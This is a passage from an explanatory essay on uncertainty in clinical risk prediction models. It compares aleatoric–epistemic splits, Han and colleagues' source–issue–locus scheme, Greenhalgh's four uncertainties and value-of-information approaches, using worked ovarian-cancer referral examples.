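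Random starting weights are also hard to place on the longer list. The networks in a group had the same training sample, specification and hospital, so their disagreement does not clearly count as estimation, model or applicability uncertainty under Barreñada and colleagues' definitions.

### Why an unreliable risk can still be useful

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a prediction model is still worth using if it improves outcomes for patients as a group, even if another model with the same overall benefit would advise some of those patients differently.

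Suppose 100 women with ovarian cancer come to a hospital where doctors working without a model would refer 80 of them to a specialist. With either model A or model B, the doctors would refer 90, without making more unnecessary referrals. Each model misses ten women, but they have only five of these in common, so for ten women the recommendation depends on which model the hospital uses. With either model, ten more women with cancer would reach a specialist than without one.

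This is a good argument for adopting a model if someone has checked that the model benefits patients like the hospital's own. It is less reassuring for the ten women whose referral depends on which model the hospital bought. Lockfisch and colleagues call such predictions arbitrary, and suggest letting a group of models make the prediction when they agree and passing the case to a doctor when they don't.

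### Intervals for one patient's risk

Riley and colleagues want developers to report an interval for every predicted risk. The most general method is the bootstrap, the kind of resampling Kompa and colleagues used for heart disease risk. Developers rebuild the model on perhaps 1,000 resamples of their training patients, repeating every step, including any selection of predictors. In each resample, some patients appear several times and others not at all. Each rebuilt model predicts a risk for a given patient, and her interval is the range of the middle 95% of these predictions. The method works for any type of model, but it can take a lot of computing.

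Some tools already show an interval around the predicted risk. CRASH, a model for traumatic brain injury, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. IMPACT, another model for the same injury, gives only a single figure. Hospitals can't easily add intervals later, because the developers would first have to release all their bootstrap models, other technical details of the fit, or the training data.

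An interval around a predicted risk can show a doctor when she needs more information. Riley and colleagues describe a study in which Fanconi and colleagues used a model to predict whether cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. Fanconi's team suggested gathering more information on any patient whose interval included the 20% decision threshold. They also found that predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, which would not have been visible from a single risk estimate for each patient.

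Taking uncertainty into account can even change the estimated risk. Riley and colleagues give the example of a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy, but the average of his bootstrap risks is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. Even a forced decision, which depends only on the average risk, therefore requires the whole spread of possible risks to calculate that average correctly.

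These intervals measure only estimation uncertainty, and Riley and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable if the data are poor or come from the wrong population. In the ovarian experiment with 10,000 patients, such an interval would look precise, at about 4 points wide on average, but would leave out most of the disagreement, which spanned 39 points when everything varied.

The effective sample size measure of Thomassen and colleagues has the same limitation. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, that a model should abstain when a prediction's effective sample size is below ten similar patients. This rule is lenient, since it would allow the prediction for the woman with a 20% risk, which has an effective sample size of 12 and an interval from 6% to 48%.

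### Flexible models and flawed data

Gruber and colleagues reject Hüllermeier and Waegeman's view that very flexible methods, such as neural networks, essentially remove model uncertainty. They object that this view assumes developers have recorded all the relevant predictors and measured them without error.

Errors in the recorded diagnoses show the problem. Suppose that doctors mislabel 5% of the patients who have a disease as healthy, and 5% of the healthy patients as ill. If the true risk for a certain group is 2%, the share of the group labelled as ill will be

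0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

A perfectly flexible model trained on a million such patients will therefore estimate the risk at 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. For a suspected blood clot, a patient whose true risk is exactly at the 2% threshold would appear to be well above it.

Missing values can cause similar errors. Most standard software drops patients with missing values by default, which in the real ovarian data would remove 31% of the women in Leuven and 53% in Rome. Gruber and colleagues show that this is harmless only if, among patients with the same predictor values, those with and without the disease are equally likely to have complete records. Suppose that 20% of women with certain scan findings have cancer, and that doctors measure CA125 in 90% of those with cancer, who often look more ill, but in only 45% of the others. The cancer rate among women with complete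 records is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or 33%, and collecting more records in the same way would not bring it down to 20%.

Gruber and colleagues are right about the danger, but their examples do not quite refute Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who add that the claim depends on other assumptions. A neural network that learns the 6.8% perfectly has no model uncertainty left in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's sense, because no other kind of model could predict the recorded labels better. The network's predictions about the disease are still wrong because the labels it learned from are wrong.

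The ovarian experiment cannot settle this dispute either, because Barreñada and colleagues use "model uncertainty" to mean not knowing which specification is best. A flexible method can leave plenty of that uncertainty because it has many settings to choose. With 10,000 training patients, the tree-based models' predictions still differed by 13 points on average when only the modelling choices varied. Changing only the training sample moved a random forest's predictions by 17 points, compared with 4 for logistic regression, but that is estimation uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect to be high for flexible methods.

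A longer list of sources still leaves disagreement over which sources are aleatoric and which are epistemic. Barreñada and colleagues count differences in measurement as epistemic, while Yusufujiang and colleagues give measurement noise as an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues calculate that errors in a predictor raise the aleatoric part, and conclude that the two categories cannot be cleanly separated.

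### What developers and doctors can do with the list

The list is useful to developers because they can act on each source. They can reduce estimation uncertainty by recruiting more patients, and model uncertainty by running pilot studies that compare types of model. For data uncertainty, they can agree on definitions, as ovarian tumour researchers have done for ultrasound findings, and record measurements as patients arrive instead of relying on old files. For population uncertainty, they can train and test the model in several hospitals and update it locally. These aims can conflict, since a large set of routine records may have worse measurements than a small, careful study, and in that case Barreñada and colleagues would put the quality of the data ahead of the number of patients.

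The aleatoric–epistemic split gives much poorer guidance here. If a team with 10,000 patients knew only that its remaining uncertainty was epistemic, it might collect more of the same data. In the ovarian experiment, that would have reduced the smallest source in the table and left the others almost unchanged.

A gynaecologist with one patient gets less from the list. She sees one model and one risk estimate, and Barreñada and colleagues admit that everything except estimation uncertainty is mostly invisible and hard to quantify. She cannot tell from an average range of 39 points whether this woman's 20% is too high or too low, or even whether the uncertainty matters. A woman whose estimated risks run from 40% to 80% has a range of 40 points, but every estimate is above the referral threshold.

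The part about applicability does help her, because it suggests things she can check. She can make sure that the CA125 result is in the system and that she measured the tumour as the developers did, and correct any mistake before the woman decides about surgery. She can also ask whether anyone has tested the model at a hospital like hers. If nobody has, she has a reason to give the 20% less weight, though she has no better number to replace it.

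Software might do some of this checking. In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) propose adding "domain" uncertainty to the usual two kinds. It depends on how likely the patient's predictor values are, given the training data. That could warn a doctor about a very unusual tumour. It would probably not warn her that the model came from a hospital with twice her own hospital's cancer rate, because a woman with ordinary scan findings would resemble patients in the training data at either hospital.

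## The case for asking what the uncertainty is about and who has it

Barreñada and colleagues' list concerns how far a doctor can trust a predicted risk. A woman deciding whether to have an operation may also be unsure who would look after her children while she recovers. *Varieties of uncertainty in health care* (Han, Klein and Arora, 2011) proposes a classification that covers both kinds of uncertainty. It sorts each uncertainty by its source, the issue it concerns and its locus, meaning the person who has it.

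Han, Babrow and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty in health care*, restate the scheme and define uncertainty as a person's conscious awareness of being ignorant. Suppose a gynaecologist reads "20%" without knowing that the figure is based on only 12 similar patients. A statistician would say the epistemic uncertainty is large, but by Han and colleagues' definition she is not uncertain about the figure.

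### Source, issue and locus

The scheme lists three sources of uncertainty. Probability is the randomness of future outcomes, as when a treatment has a 20% chance of helping. Ambiguity arises when information about a probability is missing, inadequate or imprecise, as when the chance of benefit is somewhere between 10% and 30%. Complexity comes from features of the information that make it hard to understand, such as several options or interacting risk factors. A man choosing between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring for prostate cancer might have good figures for survival, incontinence and impotence under each option and still not know which to choose.

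The issue of an uncertainty is what the person is unsure about. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, a study of medical residents, lists the scientific issues as diagnosis, prognosis, causality and treatment. Practical issues concern the system and process of care, such as which hospital would operate and how long the wait would be. Personal issues include a patient's identity, relationships and money.

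Han and colleagues show the locus of uncertainty with a diagram of two people, a patient and a clinician, each of whom is either uncertain or not. Often only the clinician is uncertain, because doctors are reluctant to tell patients how weak the evidence is. Only the patient is uncertain when she is waiting for a biopsy result that her doctor has already read. When neither is uncertain, they may both know the answer, or they may share an unnoticed mistake, as with the blood pressure model that wrongly predicted 132. The diagram does not distinguish these two cases, because unnoticed ignorance does not count as uncertainty.

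Han and colleagues call the three dimensions independent, so any source of uncertainty can combine with any issue, which makes nine combinations. A diagnostic model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates concern at most two of these, probability and ambiguity about a scientific issue, and they don't show who is aware of either.

### A woman with a 12% risk

Suppose a woman with an ovarian tumour has a predicted cancer risk of 12%, slightly above the 10% threshold for referral. She drives a delivery van and looks after her elderly father, and she doesn't know how an operation would affect either. Her gynaecologist is worried about the model, which the hospital has only just started to use, because she can't find any study that tested it on patients like hers. The gynaecologist hasn't told the patient about this concern.

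An ensemble of five models gives the woman risks of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16%. The entropy formula puts her total uncertainty at about 0.529 bits, of which 0.524 are aleatoric and less than 0.006 epistemic. A report based on this split would attribute about 99% of her predictive uncertainty to chance. Han, Klein and Arora's scheme gives a longer description of her uncertainty.

| What is uncertain | Source | Issue | Who is uncertain | What could help before the decision |
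|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the tumour is malignant | Probability | Scientific | Both | Another test, if it adds information |
| Whether the 12% holds at this hospital | Ambiguity | Scientific | Gynaecologist | Looking for a local evaluation, or asking an experienced colleague to repeat the scan |
| How to weigh the 12% against the risks of surgery | Complexity | Scientific | Patient | A clearer explanation |
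| Which hospital would operate, and when | Ambiguity | Practical | Patient | A call to the surgical centre |
| What an operation would mean for her work and her father | Probability and ambiguity | Personal | Patient | Talking to the surgeon, her employer and her family |

The aleatoric–epistemic report covers the first row and leaves out the last three. It may also mislead the gynaecologist about the second row. The five models learned from the same patients, so their agreement is not evidence that those patients resemble the ones at her hospital.

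The uncertainties in the last three rows are also the easiest to reduce. A surgeon can explain in a few minutes how soon patients usually drive again, but the report's 99% chance suggests that there is little left to find out. A better model would not fill this gap, because even if the woman knew that the risk was exactly 12%, she would still not know whether that was high enough to justify an operation whose effect on her life she cannot judge.

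The fourth column shows that the two women are worrying about different things. A gynaecologist who assumes her patient shares her doubts might respond to the patient's hesitation with more statistics about the model, when asking about the patient's work would have been more useful.

### Where three sources do not fit two kinds

Han and colleagues equate probability with aleatory uncertainty and ambiguity with epistemic uncertainty. They give complexity neither label when they introduce it, but later in the same paper they call both complexity and ambiguity epistemic, and say that epistemic uncertainty makes probabilities imprecise.

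That is true of ambiguity but not of complexity. The man with prostate cancer could have nine exact figures and still not understand what they mean for him. Data on more patients would not help him, and more figures might confuse him further. This kind of uncertainty also depends on the reader, since his surgeon may find the same figures easy to follow. If the man knows all the true probabilities, none of his uncertainty is epistemic in the statistical sense.

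Probability doesn't match aleatoric uncertainty exactly either. Han and colleagues describe probability as the randomness of future outcomes, but a tumour is already malignant or benign when the patient comes for her scan. Statisticians can call the uncertainty about the tumour aleatoric only relative to the chosen predictors. A single figure, such as the 20% chance of benefit in the example, can also reflect ignorance as well as chance, as with the two coins.

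Ambiguity covers more than an ensemble measures, because it includes doubts about whether a source is credible. Suppose one published model gives the woman a risk of 12% and another gives 25%, both with narrow intervals. Her gynaecologist has conflicting evidence, but neither model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty includes the conflict.

### Greenhalgh's four uncertainties

Greenhalgh (2013), a general practitioner, starts from the consultation rather than the concept of uncertainty. She describes visits by four of her patients and distinguishes uncertainty about the evidence, the patient's story, what is best to do for this patient, and how to work together when care involves several people and machines.

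The van driver's case involves all four. Her gynaecologist doubts whether the research on the model applies at her hospital. She also doesn't know about the father, so she can't tell why her patient keeps asking about lifting. Even with both answers, she would have to judge whether 12% justifies surgery for this woman. And if the patient's CA125 result never reached the software, the resulting uncertainty comes from a failure of collaboration.

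Greenhalgh also links each uncertainty to a way of practising medicine. Gungov (2024), in *Fundamental Uncertainty in Clinical Judgment*, quotes her list: evidence-based medicine, which uses Bayesian probabilities; narrative medicine, which works with the open-endedness of stories; case-based reasoning, which relies on ethical judgement and tacit knowledge; and multi-professional care. She thinks case-based reasoning overcomes many of the limitations of the evidence-based and narrative approaches. Her classification is more practical than Han, Klein and Arora's because a doctor who recognises the type of uncertainty also has some idea how to approach it. Aleatoric and epistemic estimates address only the uncertainty about evidence in her classification.

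A patient's story can still affect those estimates. The chest pain model of Senge and colleagues used patients' own reports of whether their pain depended on exercise. A man who has stopped climbing stairs because he fears the pain may honestly answer that it does not. His doctor enters "no", and the model treats this as a recorded fact. If she doubts the answer, she can also run the model with "yes" and see how much the risk changes, but an uncertainty estimate based on "no" alone would not prompt her to do so.

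The philosopher Gungov regards all of these uncertainties as routine and thinks a more fundamental one remains. Doctors look for the best explanation of a patient's symptoms, and in his view neither deduction nor statistics can show how uncertain that explanation is. He says the same of prognosis, but this goes too far, because doctors calculate useful risks from groups of similar patients. His point is more convincing for the patient's story, where there is no frequency to calculate from.

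### Whether to believe the model

The gynaecologist's doubt about the model is an example of a general problem that Grote and Berens (2023) discuss in *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice*. Clinicians have to judge whether an algorithm's output is trustworthy evidence for a diagnosis. This is difficult because researchers do not yet adequately understand why deep learning works, clinicians cannot see how a network reached its answer, the networks have known vulnerabilities, and the medical data used to train them may be poor.

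These doubts are about the evidence rather than the tumour. The model may be right about the tumour even if the doctor has no good way to tell. An uncertainty estimate from the same model is of limited help, because she would also have to decide whether to trust the estimate.

The doubt matters most when the doctor and the model disagree. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) quotes a question from an earlier paper by Grote and Berens about how much weight a clinician should give the algorithm's diagnosis. Suppose the gynaecologist reads the scan and puts the woman's risk at 5%, while the model's estimate is 12%. If the gynaecologist weights both equally, the average is 8.5%, which is below the 10% referral threshold. To reach the threshold, she would have to give the model about 71% of the weight. A high estimate of epistemic uncertainty might persuade her to give it less, but the right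 weight also depends on how good she is at reading scans, which the model cannot estimate.

Physicians and patients can also have different doubts about the same software. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients with prostate cancer at a hospital in Liège, Belgium, then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. They asked about a planned tool to help decide who needs a biopsy. Patients mostly wanted to know where the software's information came from and how it reached a diagnosis. Physicians asked about false positives, validation and the training data. One radiologist complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A model that abstains would address this complaint but would not answer the patients' questions.

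Koshmanova and colleagues call both groups' doubts "epistemic", but the doubts differ in a way that a doctor would need to know about before explaining the tool to a patient. They also found uncertainty about who would be responsible for a mistake, and about how the roles of doctor and patient would change. In the survey, 45% of the patients would use such a tool, 45% were unsure and 10% would not. Among those who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about losing human contact, and nearly as many about accountability. They more often rated inaccurate diagnosis as a moderate concern. Estimating predictive uncertainty would not address the two main worries. The study is small, though, and the patients were imagining a tool they had never used.

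A physician can have doubts even when the software's output is clear. *Artificial Intelligence and the Clinical Gaze*, a 2026 study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, describes software that draws boxes around suspicious tissue on the screen. These boxes can interrupt the way a physician normally examines the bowel and make her hesitate.

### Fan's link to medical AI

In *Position Paper*, Fan (2025) tries to connect Han, Klein and Arora's scheme to the uncertainty estimates AI systems produce. Fan wants medical software to estimate its uncertainty and explain the source of that uncertainty in terms that match clinical reasoning.

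Fan's account of the scheme differs from the original. Fan gives the three sources as epistemic uncertainty, aleatory uncertainty and ambiguity. In the original, ambiguity gives rise to epistemic uncertainty, so Fan counts it twice. Fan also omits complexity. Fan lists the issues as diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, with some mention of policies and workflows, and leaves out the personal issues. Fan adds healthcare institutions to those who can be uncertain. This fits the original, since Han and colleagues suggest adding relatives, other professionals and policymakers.

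Fan changes the list of sources again when matching them to AI. Aleatory uncertainty corresponds to noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty to limited training data or unfamiliar cases. "Distributional" uncertainty, about patients unlike those in the training data, replaces ambiguity. The new list has no counterpart for Fan's own example of ambiguity, in which several radiologists read the same image differently.

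Distributional uncertainty comes closer to the gynaecologist's worry than the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Fan suggests estimating it from reconstruction error, which is how badly a network reproduces a patient's data after learning to reproduce the training data. Like Aldoma and colleagues' "domain" uncertainty, this could flag an unusual tumour but probably not a difference in cancer rates between hospitals. Fan also counts missing values as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, so a missing CA125 result would be treated as chance even if the laboratory had it on file.

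Locus also changes meaning. Han and colleagues use it for the person who is uncertain, but Fan's mapping uses it for the person who receives the explanation. Clinicians would get intervals or probability distributions, and patients would get explanations that are "interpretable and reassuring". The van driver would therefore get a gentler account of the model's uncertainty, and the software would have nowhere to record her own.

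It also isn't obvious that the explanation should be reassuring. Han and colleagues argue that how to communicate uncertainty depends on the goal. When the evidence for an intervention is weak, it is appropriate to inform patients and put off the decision, which makes them more uncertain. Persuading them, which makes them less uncertain, can be appropriate when the evidence is strong. Nobody has tested the van driver's model at her hospital, so a reassuring explanation might give her more confidence in the 12% than her gynaecologist has.

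### Overlap, evidence and usefulness

Pomare, Churruca and colleagues (2019), in *A revised model of uncertainty in complex healthcare settings*, tested whether the three issues cover what health professionals are unsure about. They screened 2,285 articles, kept 94 and tried to classify the uncertainties described in those articles as scientific, practical or personal. Some did not fit, so they proposed a revised model. According to *Navigating the uncertainty*, a paper on vaccine hesitancy, the revised model adds uncertainty about systems and about ethics, and treats the categories as overlapping.

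The van driver's case shows the overlap. How soon she could drive again is partly a question of prognosis, which makes it scientific, but she asks because of her job, which makes it personal. A gynaecologist who thought of it only as personal might refer her to a social worker when the surgeon could answer part of it. Han and colleagues also have trouble with the boundaries. They list ethical and financial issues among the personal ones, then name moral beliefs and financial concerns as examples of what the scheme does not include.

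*Tolerating uncertainty about conceptual models of uncertainty in health care* (Han and Djulbegovic, 2019) discussed the revised model in the same issue of the journal. Han and colleagues' paper contains a general reply to such criticism. They grant that the scheme is not exhaustive, but argue that conceptual models are simplifications that are neither true nor false, only more or less useful for a purpose, and that users should add or merge categories as needed. Han and others had already done this for genome sequencing by identifying more specific sources and issues.

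This is a fair defence of a checklist, but it also means that a case that fits the categories badly can't count against the scheme. The scheme can then be tested only by whether using it helps. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* notes that Han, Klein and Arora did not derive their categories from empirical data, but describes them as useful for classifying situations in practice.

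Other researchers have found the categories usable. *It's okay to not know …* built a training programme for medical teachers around the scheme. *Dealing with uncertain results from chromosomal microarray and exome sequencing* used it to plan interviews with professionals who handle unclear prenatal genetic results. Both studied professionals, so they cannot show whether patients fare better when their doctors know the categories. Han and colleagues concede that the scheme is purely descriptive and that its broader value "remains to be established". *How Physicians Manage Medical Uncertainty* (Han, Strout and colleagues, 2021) later studied what hospital doctors do about uncertainty and sorted their strategies into another taxonomy.

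The scheme probably adds little for good doctors, who already ask patients about their work and families. It may help more in designing software or a consultation around a predicted risk, where people can easily forget whatever the model does not calculate.

Most of the scheme's categories are things no model can calculate from a scan and a blood test, but researchers can study them by listening to consultations. For *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, at least two raters coded every recorded consultation. They noted which of 12 topics each expression of uncertainty concerned, and whether the doctor said "I don't know" outright or only implied it. This is too slow for everyday care, but a gynaecologist can ask a patient what worries her about the operation.

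The lack of a common scale is more serious. Nobody can add 0.5 bits of uncertainty about a diagnosis to a daughter's worry about her father, or say which is larger. A gynaecologist with ten minutes left in the appointment would have five uncertainties sorted in three ways, with no indication of which ones could change the woman's choice.

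## The case for sorting uncertainty by the decision it affects

A gynaecologist who has no time to look into every uncertainty can ask whether anything she could learn before making a decision would change it. If not, she can leave that uncertainty alone, whatever its source. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the expected improvement from learning something before choosing. Some statisticians and machine learning researchers want to classify uncertainty by whether learning more would improve the decision, instead of by its source.

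### Three women and one referral

Suppose that referral to a cancer centre gains a woman 9 units of benefit if her tumour is malignant and costs her 1 unit if it is benign. Without a referral she gains and loses nothing. If her risk of cancer is p, the expected gain from referral is

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

This is positive when p is above 10%, so these values match the usual referral threshold.

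Half of the models in an ensemble put Anna's risk at 2%, and the other half put it at 22%. The average is 12%, so her gynaecologist refers her, for an expected gain of 0.2 units. If the gynaecologist could first find out which half is right, Anna would be referred only if her risk were 22%, for an expected gain of 1.2 units. At 2%, she would not need the referral and her gain would be 0. The two risks are equally likely, so finding out would raise the expected gain to 0.6 units, and is therefore worth 0.4 units.

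All the models give Beth a risk of 12%, and they were trained on data from thousands of women like her. But a new blood test would sort such women into two equal groups, one with a risk of 2% and the other with 22%. The calculation is the same as for Anna, so the test is worth 0.4 units. In a report based on the usual split, Beth's uncertainty would still count as aleatoric, because the models agree.

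Half of the models put Carol's risk at 15% and half put it at 25%. Her average risk is 20%, and referral has an expected gain of 1 unit. She should be referred whether her true risk is 15% or 25%, so finding out which is correct is worth nothing to her, even though this uncertainty is epistemic.

| | Current predictions | What she could find out | Usual label | Expected gain now | Expected gain after finding out |
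|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Half 2%, half 22% | Which models are right | Epistemic | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Beth | All 12% | Blood test result (2% or 22%) | Aleatoric | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Carol | Half 15%, half 25% | Which models are right | Epistemic | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even if Carol's models disagreed more, her uncertainty might still not affect the decision. If the models were split between 15% and 85%, the entropy formula would give 0.39 bits of epistemic uncertainty, about five times Anna's 0.08. But Carol would go to the cancer centre either way, because 15% and 85% are both above 10%.

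If the decision can't wait, Anna and Beth should both accept the referral, because each has a 12% risk. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) state the general rule that someone forced to decide should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede the same point in their remark on forced decisions.

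Anna's and Beth's cases differ when there is time to gather more information. Beth's blood test might come back in two days, while a study to find out which of Anna's models is right would probably help only later patients. Beth's gynaecologist should order the test only if its drawbacks, such as cost and delay, add up to less than 0.4 units, or 40% of the harm of a needless referral.

The same calculation applies to the van driver, for whom five models gave risks of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16%. Learning which model is right would be worth only 0.04 units, because only a risk of 8% would change the decision, and at that risk a referral does little harm on average.

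### Measuring uncertainty by what it costs

Bickford Smith and colleagues make this idea the basis of a general theory. They begin with a decision and a loss function, which specifies how bad each action is for each possible truth. A person then picks the action with the lowest expected loss, given what she believes. That lowest expected loss is their measure of her uncertainty:

uncertainty = expected loss of the best available action

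Uncertainty about a referral can be measured as the expected loss compared with a doctor who knew the diagnosis. Missing a cancer loses 9 units and a needless referral loses 1. If the probability of cancer is p, the expected loss is 9p without a referral and 1 − p with one, and the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. Beth's risk is 12%, so her uncertainty is 0.88 units. After the blood test, it would be 0.18 units if her risk is 2% and 0.78 if her risk is 22%, an average of 0.48. The test therefore reduces her uncertainty by an average of 0.4 units, which is also the test's value.

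On this measure, uncertainty is highest at a risk of 10%, where referring and not referring are equally bad, whereas entropy is highest at 50%. A hospital that used entropy to choose which scans a second gynaecologist should read would start with women whose risk is 50%, though a second reading would rarely overturn their referrals. Women at 9% or 11% would come much later, even though a small change in their estimated risk could reverse the decision.

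The definition gives variance when the loss is squared error and entropy when the loss is logarithmic, as in Sale and colleagues' formulas. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that people making different decisions should not necessarily use the same measure. Entropy suits someone who grades forecasts by a logarithmic score, but a gynaecologist has no such reason to use it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also define the reduction in uncertainty as the current uncertainty minus the expected uncertainty after collecting new data. The result depends on the loss function, the method that turns data into predictions, and how people choose which data to collect. With unlimited data, this definition splits uncertainty exactly into reducible and irreducible parts. Because real data is always limited, they advise focusing less on the split and more on estimating how much a particular, limited batch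 of data would help.

### Too many quantities for two labels

Bickford Smith and colleagues also explain why they would give up the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". They found that influential work from 2016 and 2017 by Gal, Kendall and others used each word for several different quantities.

"Aleatoric" could mean the variation in the training data, the variation in the test data, the uncertainty the model would still have after unlimited training, or the average uncertainty of the models in the current ensemble. "Epistemic" could mean how much unlimited data would reduce the model's uncertainty, the uncertainty about the model's internal weights, or mutual information. Some of these are equal in special cases, but in general they all differ.

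The aleatoric uncertainty a model reports can be much larger than the variation among the patients it is used for. Suppose developers train a model only on women who had surgery, and 40% of those with certain scan findings had cancer. Among all women with the same findings who come to a clinic, the rate is 10%. With unlimited surgical records, the model would predict a 40% risk, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The variation among the clinic's own patients is only 0.47 bits. A doctor who reads that a patient's "aleatoric uncertainty" is 0.97 bits could easily think this figure describes the women at her clinic.

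Mutual information is also a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on simulated problems simple enough to calculate exactly. With few observations, it could be far from the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. They also cite earlier experiments in which assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which they suggest is why it still helps developers choose which data to collect.

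### No single best measure

Hüllermeier's group has moved partly towards this view. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) keep the aleatoric–epistemic split but argue that no formula for it is best for every task. As in their earlier work, they define epistemic uncertainty as the expected loss that knowing the true probabilities would avoid. For the referral decision, that loss is 0.4 units for Anna and zero for Carol.

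Hofman and colleagues tried logarithmic loss, squared loss and zero-one loss, which counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With zero-one loss, epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever all the models have the same most likely label, however much their probabilities differ. This gives the right answer for Carol but the wrong one for Anna. A benign tumour is the more likely diagnosis under all her models, so her epistemic uncertainty would be zero, although finding out which model is right is worth 0.4 units. Zero-one loss counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. In most medical decisions, some errors are worse than others, a case Hofman and colleagues leave to future work.

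For abstention, they prove that a model should set cases aside in order of total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss used to judge the results. They tested this with a random forest that predicts the type of trees on a piece of land. Averaged over all possible shares of cases set aside, the error rate was 0.204 when they ranked cases by total uncertainty with the matching zero-one loss, 0.217 with squared loss and 0.234 with logarithmic loss. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty alone gave error rates between 0.233 and 0.276. When they judged the results by logarithmic or squared loss, the matching loss performed almost the same as the next best choice.

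The proof is more useful than the experiment because it does not depend on the dataset. It supports Yang and colleagues' choice to set aside radiotherapy patients by total uncertainty. It also counts against the common practice of testing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately by how well each ranks cases for rejection. Hofman and colleagues call this practice "somewhat questionable" and cite earlier work from their own group as an example.

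Other measures did better on other tasks. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on everyday photographs and then showed them pictures of house numbers. In an ensemble, mutual information ranked an unfamiliar picture above a familiar one 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the zero-one version. They caution that which measure does better may depend on the kind of unfamiliar picture.

The order reversed when they used epistemic uncertainty to choose which images an expert should label next. In one test on blood cell images, they started with 200 labelled images and added 200 at a time. The zero-one version needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. Their explanation is that an image adds little if all the models already agree on its label, even if some are more confident than others.

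These are mainly developers' tasks, and none of the experiments involved a decision about a patient. The experiments still give reason to doubt that a hospital could use one good "epistemic uncertainty" score from its software for every purpose.

### The value of a better model

Clinical statisticians have applied the value of information to whole prediction models. In *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022) consider a group that recommends aggressive treatment for heart attack patients whose risk of dying within 30 days is above 2%. This threshold implies that the benefit of treating someone who needs it is 49 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't (98 ÷ 2).

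Researchers fitted a model to 1,000 patients from a trial of 40,830. Treating everyone had an expected net benefit of 0.0478, and using the model raised it to 0.0484. Knowing the correct risk for each combination of predictors would raise it to 0.0489. This further gain of 0.0005 is equivalent to five more correctly treated patients per 10,000, with no additional needless treatment. Both gains are small, but knowing the correct risks would increase the model's advantage over treating everyone by 87%. For a model fitted to all 40,830 patients, it would increase that advantage by only 0.4%.

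Sadatsafavi and colleagues intend this figure to help developers decide whether to recruit more patients. It normally covers only the kind of uncertainty Anna has. But if the developers left out a strong predictor because it is hard to measure, they can put it back for this calculation. The result combines what they lose by having too few patients with what they lose by not measuring the predictor. In effect, this adds Anna's kind of uncertainty to Beth's without anyone having to decide which is aleatoric.

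### Systems that ask questions and order tests

Beth's doctor had one test to consider, but in most consultations a doctor chooses among many questions and tests, and each answer affects what she should ask next. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the aleatoric–epistemic split is especially unhelpful for software that has to choose its questions in this way.

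They propose that researchers study what the user has not yet said, which may include important facts or even what she wants. More training cannot supply this information, because no collection of medical texts records when this patient's pain began. They also want research on which follow-up questions a chatbot should ask, and on how it can explain in words which possibilities remain and what information would decide between them.

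A chatbot that asks too many questions will lose the user's interest, but if it asks none, it must either give a long, vague answer that covers every possibility or make assumptions that the user cannot see. Kirchhof and colleagues leave the right balance to future research, though they suggest that software could choose questions by how much they would reduce uncertainty, measured as mutual information.

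The referral example shows a weakness in that suggestion. A test that sorted women with a 50% risk into groups at 15% and 85% would provide 0.39 bits of information about the diagnosis, while Beth's blood test provides only 0.08 bits. Software that ranked tests by mutual information would place the first test far higher, even though it could not change any referral. The software should instead rank tests by value of information, which would put Beth's first, and stop when no further question or test is worth its burden. Even this rule can stop too early if the software evaluates tests one at a time, since two tests can be useful only in combination.

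Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the best language model recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That model, a version of GPT-3.5, is now several generations old, and newer systems can work through entire medical cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced SDBench, a test of this ability, and MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system. In SDBench, a language model holds the patient's record and reveals findings only on request. The doctor or AI system being tested chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to give a diagnosis. The score depends on whether the diagnosis is right and how much the tests would have cost.

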